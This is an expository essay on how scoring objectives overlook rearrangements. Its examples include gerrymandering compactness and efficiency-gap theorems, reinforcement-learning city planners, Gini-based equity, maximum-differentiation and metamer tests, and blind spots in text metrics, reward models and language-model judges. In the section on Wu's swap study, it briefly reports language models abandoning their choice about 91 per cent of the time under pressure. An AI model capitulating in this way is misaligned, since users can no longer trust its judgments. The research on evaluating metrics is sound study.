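A district's Polsby-Popper score, which is 4π times its area divided by the square of its perimeter, is 1 for a circle, about 0.79 for a square and 0.50 for a strip four times as long as it is wide. The score depends only on the district's outline, so it stays the same if voters of different parties swap homes.

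A party can gain an advantage with very compact districts. Alexeev and Mixon (2017), in *Partisan gerrymandering with geographically compact districts*, study a circular state that a straight line divides into two districts with equal numbers of voters. They prove that half-circles are the best possible shapes by three kinds of compactness measure. In their model, each person is equally likely to vote for either party, and one party chooses the angle of the line.

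Suppose the party drawing the line has slightly more than half the votes. Rotating the line half a turn swaps the two districts. If the party started with more votes in the left-hand district than in the right-hand one, it ends with fewer there, so at some angle in between, its votes divide about evenly. Its overall lead then gives it a majority in both districts. A party with fewer than half the votes can't win both, but it can usually find an angle at which it wins one. With many voters, the party that draws the line wins both districts about half the time and neither only 4 per cent of the time. On average it wins 73 per cent of the districts.

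Alexeev and Mixon also tried straight lines on real votes instead of coin tosses, using Wisconsin's almost even presidential vote of 2016. They repeatedly cut the state into regions with nearly equal populations until it had eight districts. One set of cuts gave the Republicans a majority in all eight, and another gave the Democrats a majority in seven.

An oddly shaped district can be useful evidence of manipulation as long as mapmakers have no reason to avoid odd shapes. Once a law requires compactness, a party can search through the compact maps for the one that gives it the most seats. The requirement rules out some unfair maps, but it may still leave one that gives the party the seats it wants.

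### An impossibility theorem for districts

One response is to measure the political result directly. The efficiency gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by the total number of votes. Wasted votes are all the votes for a losing candidate and the winner's votes beyond the half needed to win. Nicholas Stephanopoulos and Eric McGhee, who proposed the measure, suggested treating a gap of 8 per cent or more as a sign of a possible gerrymander.

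In *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering*, Alexeev and Mixon (2017) prove that this can conflict with compactness. They consider a square state with two parties and three requirements.

1. **Equal size.** Apart from rounding, the number of voters in every district is within a fraction δ of the average, where δ is less than 1.
2. **Compactness.** Every district satisfies perimeter² ≤ C × area for some fixed C, which means that its Polsby–Popper score is at least 4π/C.
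3. **Partisan efficiency.** Whenever the parties' shares of the vote differ by less than β, the efficiency gap in either direction is less than ½ − α, where α and β are positive.

For any values of δ, C, α and β, however loose, and any number of districts, there is a distribution of voters for which no map meets all three requirements. This holds even if districts can consist of separate pieces. The third requirement is very weak, since a tiny α allows a gap of almost 50 per cent.

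The proof uses a state made up of many small squares, each with the same number of voters and a slight majority for party A. A compact district has a limited perimeter, so its boundary cuts through relatively few squares, and most of the district consists of whole squares where A has a majority. If the squares are small enough, the voters in the cut squares can't change the result, so A wins every compact district. Party B wastes all of its votes, which are nearly half the total, while A wastes almost none, so the gap is close to 50 per cent.

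Alexeev and Mixon illustrate this with 64 squares, each with five voters for A and four for B. Two ways of drawing five districts give very different results.

| Map | Lowest Polsby–Popper score | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| Straight cuts that ignore the parties | over 0.70 | over 38% (A wins all five) |
| Drawn by hand to reduce the gap | about 0.12 | about 2% |

A proposed rule that flags scores below 0.20 would mark maps of the second kind as suspicious, although they treat the parties much more equally.

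The theorem doesn't show that real states face this choice. If one party's voters all live in the west and the other's in the east, compact districts with a small gap are easy to draw. Most states are between the two extremes, and Alexeev and Mixon leave open how mixed a state must be for the conflict to arise. They suggest Massachusetts as a possible case, because Democrats held all of its seats in Congress in 2017 even though its districts were not oddly shaped.

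The same problem affects districts meant to give a minority group a majority. *Compact majority-minority districts almost never exist* (2024) proves that when the group is spread through the population in a random pattern, the boundary of such a district has to split a constant fraction of the precincts. This makes the boundary so twisted that any reasonable measure of compactness should detect it. Districts can avoid this when the minority lives in clusters.

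### City planners that learn from a score

Software can also learn to arrange whole neighbourhoods. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *The AI Economist*) published a reinforcement-learning system for city planning. According to *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its plans improve access to services and green space. *Research on the Spatial Data Intelligent Foundation Model* (2024) describes what appears to be the same method. The system represents the neighbourhood as a graph, chooses land uses and road layouts step by step, and outperforms human designs on objective metrics in both artificial and real communities.

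This is good evidence that the system can optimise its metrics, but weaker evidence that its plans would make better places to live, because human planners usually have aims that the metrics leave out, such as preserving a street that people like.

A score for access depends on location, since moving a clinic away from the homes around it makes the score worse. But it can still miss other rearrangements. Suppose the score is the average of three shares, those of homes within 500 metres of a clinic, of a school and of a park, and each share is 80 per cent. The score is then 80 per cent whether the same homes lack all three or different homes lack each one.

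| Which homes are too far away | Score | Homes with all three | Homes with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 20% for each service | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| A different 20% for each service | 80% | 40% | 0% |

The score is also the same whether the households that miss out are rich or poor, and whether their nearest clinic is 600 metres or 6 kilometres away.

*Intelli-Planner* (2026), a more recent system, adds a language model that recommends a use for each area based on the planning goals and the current plan. Its tests cover communities in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid, with 500 metres as the distance for local services. It weights its metrics equally and adds them up.

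The metrics can have unequal influence even when their weights are equal. If a planner can raise a service score from 0.4 to 0.9 but a green-space score only from 0.50 to 0.55, services can add ten times as much to the total. A system that has to choose between them will mostly improve services. As with Marxan's boundary weight, it would help to compare several plans made with different weights before choosing one.

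*Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning* extends this work to plans that coordinate land use with public transport. These plans account for a relationship between places that a score for local services might miss, but they also give the planner another aim to weigh against the rest.

### Where to put the clinics

Analysts who choose sites for clinics must decide whether their measure of fairness should consider location. *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (Shehadeh and Snyder, 2021) describes anonymous indices such as the Gini, and also geographical equity, which means that unmet need should be similar across areas. Suppose eight villages of equal size are at the following distances from their nearest clinic.

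| Plan | Four northern villages (km) | Four southern villages (km) | Gini | Gap between regional averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.33 | 8 km |
| B | 2, 2, 10, 10 | 2, 2, 10, 10 | 0.33 | 0 km |

The average and the longest distance are also the same in both plans. An analyst who wants geographical equity can add the gap between areas to the objective, or cap unmet need in every area.

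Comparing areas brings back the modifiable areal unit problem. If plan B's villages at 2 km are all on the coast and those at 10 km are all inland, comparing the coast with inland gives an 8 km gap. Shehadeh and Snyder also list socioeconomic equity, under which poorer groups shouldn't have more unmet need than richer ones. This can conflict with geographical equity if most poor people live in one region, because improving their access may require giving that region more than an equal share of the clinics.

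Analysts may also choose a measure for convenience. The Gini is hard to optimise because it has a total in its denominator, and hard to weigh against distances or costs because it has no units. The sum of absolute differences between all pairs has units, and standard software can handle it as a linear program. But it is just as anonymous as the Gini, so switching to it speeds up the calculation without adding any information about the map.

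### Conflicting demands and empty reserves

Planners sometimes want a reserve system to be both compact and spread out, but these goals conflict. One large reserve has a short boundary, but a single fire or oil spill could destroy all of it. Marxan therefore also lets planners require that a species occur in several places a minimum distance apart. In the four-by-four grid, requiring at least two separate reserves excludes both the row and the block. The most compact plan left has a boundary of 12 instead of 8, however high the boundary weight. The right balance depends on how likely such a disaster is and how much a species suffers from living in smaller reserves.

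A high boundary weight can also lead Marxan to protect nothing, because an empty plan has no boundary. Suppose that in the small grid b and the penalty factor F are both 1, and R, the lowest cost of meeting the target, is 4. An empty plan then has no cost and no boundary, and its penalty is 1 × 4 × 1 = 4, so its score is lower than the block's 15 and it wins. If F is 4, the empty plan scores 16 and the block wins. Serra-Sogas and colleagues advise planners to look at the map after choosing a weight and check that it still meets the targets.

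## How to find out which rearrangements an objective misses

A planner looking at a map can see that it protects nothing, but may overlook a fault that matters only to some residents. A more systematic check is to show people two outcomes with the same score and ask which they prefer. If the objective included everything they cared about, they would have no reason to prefer either one, so a consistent preference is evidence that the objective leaves something out. The check has five steps.

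1. List the rearrangements that provably leave the score unchanged.
2. Generate pairs of outcomes that differ only by such a rearrangement.
3. Ask the people affected to choose between the two.
4. Look for a feature that explains their choices.
5. Test that feature on new pairs and new people.

For a formula that treats every unit alike, such as the Gini coefficient, the list in step 1 includes every rearrangement. To prove this, it is enough to check swaps of neighbours in the list. Repeating such swaps can produce any order, so if none of them ever changes the score, no rearrangement does. A list of 20 units has only 19 of these swaps. If nobody can read the code that computes the score, an analyst can try the swaps on many random lists. A single change in the score proves that the swap can affect it, while a long run without changes is strong evidence, but not proof, that the swap never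 does.

### Two maps with the same Gini

Suppose a town has 20 districts of equal population in four rows of five. Ten districts have an average income of 1 and ten have 3, so the Gini across districts is 0.25 however the districts are arranged. The only hospital is in the southern half.

| Map | Gini | Sum of neighbour differences | Poor districts in the hospital's half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: poor north, rich south | 0.25 | 10 | 0 |
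| B: rich and poor alternate | 0.25 | 62 | 5 |
| C: rich north, poor south | 0.25 | 10 | 10 |

If 61 of 100 residents choose B over A, they may want rich and poor people to live side by side, or they may just want more poor people to live near the hospital. Map C helps to tell these explanations apart.

| Choice | If people want rich and poor to mix | If people want the poor near the hospital |
|---|---|---|
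| A or B | B | B |
| B or C | B | C |
| A or C | No preference | C |

The most useful pairs are those on which the explanations disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) make the same point about neural network models of human vision, where rival theories often make similar predictions.

Software can help find candidate features. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searched chatbot answers for whatever separated the preferred ones from the rejected ones. Without being told what to look for, it found length, formatting and apologetic refusals. These are only correlations, which is why step 5 matters.

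### How many people to ask

If all 100 residents are indifferent and choose at random, the number who choose B averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The probability of 61 or more is

P(X ≥ 61) = Σₖ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018,

where the sum runs from k = 61 to 100 and C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 100. An equally lopsided vote for A would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, or about 0.035. With 60 votes it would be 0.057, which just misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

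If 61 people vote for B, the share of the whole town that prefers B could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 70 per cent. A survey of this size can also miss a real preference. If 60 per cent of the town prefers B, fewer than half of such surveys would give B at least 61 votes. With 200 people, the chance of a significant result rises to roughly four in five.

These calculations assume that the choices are independent. Ten people who each answer ten times provide much less information about a town than 100 people who each answer once. The same is true of ten families whose members discuss the question before answering. Testing many pairs also produces false alarms, as testing many groups does. If nobody cares about the difference within any pair, about one pair in 20 will still seem to matter at the 0.05 threshold.

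A vote of 50 to 50 is harder to interpret, because everyone may be indifferent, or half the town may strongly want mixed neighbourhoods while the other half strongly opposes them. To find out which, the analyst can show each person four pairs of maps, with one mixed and one divided map in each pair.

| Times a person chose the mixed map | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 indifferent people (expected) | 6 | 25 | 38 | 25 | 6 |
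| Two groups of 50 with opposite preferences | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The mixed map gets 200 of the 400 votes in both rows, but the individual records are completely different. The four pairs should use different maps, because people who see the same pair again may repeat their last answer from memory. The analyst should also record who the residents are, as they would for chatbot raters.

### Choosing informative pairs

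Twenty districts with different incomes have 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible orders. Looking at all of them, one per second, would take 77 billion years. With only two income levels, as in the example, there are 184,756 maps, but still about 17 billion pairs of maps.

We would learn little from showing people random pairs of maps, because most pairs would look similar and people might seem indifferent even if they cared a great deal about segregation. On a random map, rich and poor districts meet at about 16 of the 31 borders, and only two of the 184,756 maps are perfect checkerboards.

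A better method is to hold one measure fixed and push another to its extremes. Maps A and B, for example, have the same Gini but the lowest and highest possible sums of neighbour differences. Wang and Simoncelli (2008) developed this method in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* to compare measures of image quality. They compared the mean squared error (MSE), calculated pixel by pixel between a damaged photograph and the original, with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches and averages the results.

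They added random noise to a photograph and then altered the noisy image in small steps. Let g₁ be the direction of change that raises the MSE fastest, and g₂ the direction that raises the SSIM fastest. Each step followed

g₂ − [(g₂ · g₁) / (g₁ · g₁)] g₁,

which is g₂ without the part that would change the MSE. A small correction then brought the MSE back to exactly its old value. Repeating this produced the image with the best SSIM they could find at that MSE, and going the other way produced the worst. They then swapped the two measures to get images with the same SSIM but very different MSEs.

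Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 pairs made from ten photographs at ten levels of noise. They saw each pair twice, next to the original. With little noise, they couldn't tell the images apart. With more noise, they reliably chose the image with the better SSIM when the MSEs were equal, so the MSE was missing something they could see. When the SSIMs were equal, the average preference was weaker, which Wang and Simoncelli count in favour of the SSIM.

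At high noise levels, however, the average was weaker partly because the five people disagreed with each other. For one pair from an early trial that Wang and Simoncelli (2005) presented, one person chose the top image twice, two chose the bottom image twice, and two chose each image once. That alone proves little, because if all five had chosen by tossing a coin, there would be a 50% chance that at least three of them repeated their first choice. The full experiment is better evidence because each person gave 20 answers at each noise level for each type of pair.

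The search can get stuck before it reaches the most extreme images, so if people can't tell a pair apart, the measure may be good or the search may have failed. A clear preference is much more informative, because it proves that the measure held fixed has missed something. Ma, Duanmu and colleagues extend the approach to groups of models in *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, to compare them using few human judgments.

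### Images that only a network finds alike

Maximum differentiation requires a second measure, so you need some idea of what the first one might miss. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that doesn't require this. A model metamer is an input that produces the same response in a network as another input, although the two may look nothing alike.

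To make one, they recorded how a network responded to a photograph at one stage of its processing. They started from random noise and adjusted it until it produced almost the same response at that stage. Because later stages depend only on earlier ones, the network gave the altered noise the same label as the photograph.

People tried to sort these images into 16 categories, such as types of animal or vehicle. For all ten vision networks in the main tests, people did worse with images matched at later stages, and by the last stages they did little better than guessing. The results were similar for two speech networks, where people tried to identify one of 793 words. Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognise but didn't solve the problem.

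Other networks also did poorly on the metamers that people found hard, which suggests that each network ignores some things the others don't. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, since people more easily recognised images that were matched to several networks at once.

Feather and colleagues asked people to name what they saw, because people can notice many differences that don't matter for the task. Similarly, any resident can tell map A from map B, but that doesn't mean they care which one they live in.

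Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, applied the method to graph neural networks, which should ignore the names of the points in a graph. But several standard designs also responded almost identically to graphs with quite different connections or with different data at each point. The researchers measured the differences between graphs with similarity formulas instead of asking people, so it is unclear how many of these differences anyone would care about.

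### Shuffled and damaged text

Researchers don't need a survey when one outcome is obviously worse, such as a story with its sentences shuffled. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged good texts in many ways and checked whether automatic quality scores fell, in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*.

One of these scores, MAUVE, rates how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers. He et al. took 1,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and scrambled ten consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) in each.

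| Scrambled part | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.916 | 0.342 |
| Middle | 0.943 | 0.603 |
| End | 0.020 | 0.242 |

The default version used the language model GPT-2, and its score hardly changed unless the damage was at the end. This is because it takes its numbers from the last token, and GPT-2 mostly attends to nearby words. The RoBERTa version detected scrambled words anywhere, but it failed another test in which He and colleagues switched whole sentences. A version with a third model, ELECTRA, passed that test. He and colleagues point out that even a score that passes every test may miss other errors.

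A score can also fail by reacting as strongly to harmless changes as to damage. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing how scores react to nine kinds of damage and to harmless paraphrases of the same passages. It expresses each reaction as a multiple of the score's normal variation between samples of human text. The GPT-2 version of MAUVE had a reaction of 24.5 to shuffled sentences and 27.3 to paraphrases, so a large reaction did not indicate damage. The paper's own score, which uses the internal state of a large language model prompted to consider coherence, had a reaction of 358 to shuffled sentences and 6 to paraphrases. At the highest severity, it distinguished all nine kinds of damage from paraphrasing, as did the same language model when simply prompted to rate each passage.

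An objective can sometimes ignore order without harm. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that language models could extract the answer from a chain of reasoning almost as well when its lines were shuffled. A shuffled chain is fine for a user who only wants the answer, but not for a student who wants to follow the argument.

### Reward models and language-model judges

Similar tests exist for reward models, including those that pick the best of several answers. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested models that score solutions to mathematics problems. Deleting the question changed the scores least, pairing solutions with the wrong questions changed them more, and altering the numbers in the question often changed them most. So rearranging the questions did affect the scores, even though the models could largely do without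 the questions.

In one test, a language model solved 64.4 per cent of problems on its own. When a reward model chose the best of 16 attempts, this rose to 66.5 per cent, or 66.1 per cent if the reward model wasn't given the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions more on whether they are consistent than on whether they answer the question. That may be right, but a solution often reveals the question, and the reward model added only about two points even with the question, so removing it had little room to lower the score.

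Developers also ask language models to judge answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a test kit that makes some changes that should alter a judge's verdict and some that shouldn't, such as adding blank lines. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, asked a small model to choose between original texts and damaged copies, some with their sentences shuffled, and presented each pair in both orders. In English the model chose the original 81.5 per cent of the time, but it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63 per cent of pairs. The test used just ten texts per language, and KC doesn't report the results for shuffling separately.

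A language model used as a judge may not apply the criterion it is given. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criterion for 1,000 health conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8 per cent of verdicts changed with Google's Gemma and 32.2 per cent with Meta's LLaMA. Stronger models may do better, but an analyst who wants to use a language model in place of residents should first check that its answers match those of real residents.

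### Asking which outcomes are alike

People who disagree about which outcome is better may still agree about which outcomes are similar. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use similarity judgments to teach robots what matters to people. They show a person three robot movements and ask which two are most alike. Two movements may look different but both keep a coffee mug low over the table and away from a laptop. Someone who pairs them is probably paying attention to the mug's height and its distance from the laptop.

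The robot learns to represent each movement as a short list of numbers. If the person says that a and b are alike and c is the odd one out, training lowers

max(d(a, b) − d(a, c) + m, 0),

along with the same expression with a and b swapped. Here d is the squared distance between two lists, and m is a safety margin. The expression reaches zero once a is closer to b than to c by at least m. The robot can then learn what a particular person prefers from choices between movements, using the short lists instead of the raw data.

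In one simulation, 2,037 numbers described each movement of a robot arm, but the simulated person cared about only four features, such as whether the arm held things upright. A method that learned from answers to similarity questions captured these features better than methods that learned without human answers or from preferences about particular tasks. With real people, the improvement was statistically significant but much smaller. Bobu and colleagues partly blame the display, which made the movements hard to compare. Some people also struggled to weigh one feature against another.

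The same question would work for the three maps. Someone who cares only about mixing would say A and C are alike, because both separate rich from poor, while someone who cares only about the hospital would see them as the most different pair. Residents who want mixing and those who oppose it would give the same answer, so their opposite preferences wouldn't cancel out.

### Whose preferences, and which ones?

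How an analyst asks a question can influence the answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot responses and then explain why. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected when asking for the explanation. Participants did not notice 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response.

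This is a good reason to vary the order, colours and wording of a map survey, and to trust only preferences that survive these changes. It doesn't prove that the participants' original choices were arbitrary, because the page didn't show both responses side by side and the participants had little at stake. In earlier work on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Language models have related weaknesses. When Wu pressured them to change a choice, the typical model did so about 91 per cent of the time.

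A survey of residents also leaves out people who aren't there. If rising rents have driven poor families out of a town, those who remain may approve of the new map. An analyst can look for former residents, commuters and people on housing waiting lists, but can't ask people who aren't born yet. Current residents can try to answer for them, but may assume that future residents will want the same things as current ones.

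The objective may need to ignore even a reliable preference. Suppose 61 of 100 residents had chosen the divided map A over B because they didn't want poor neighbours. The test would have correctly found something that the Gini misses, but adding that preference to the objective would reward segregation.

Follow-up pairs can help find the reason. The analyst could tell people that schools, rents and crime are the same on both maps. If the preference disappears, it was probably about those things, and the planner can deal with them directly. If it remains, people care about who their neighbours are. That isn't always prejudice, since some groups cluster by choice.

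In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a count of preferences should include personal preferences, which concern what people get for themselves, and leave out external preferences, which concern what others get. This general rule would exclude a wish to keep the poor in their own half of town for its own sake. But it would also exclude the wish of a rich resident who chose map C so that poor people could live near the hospital.
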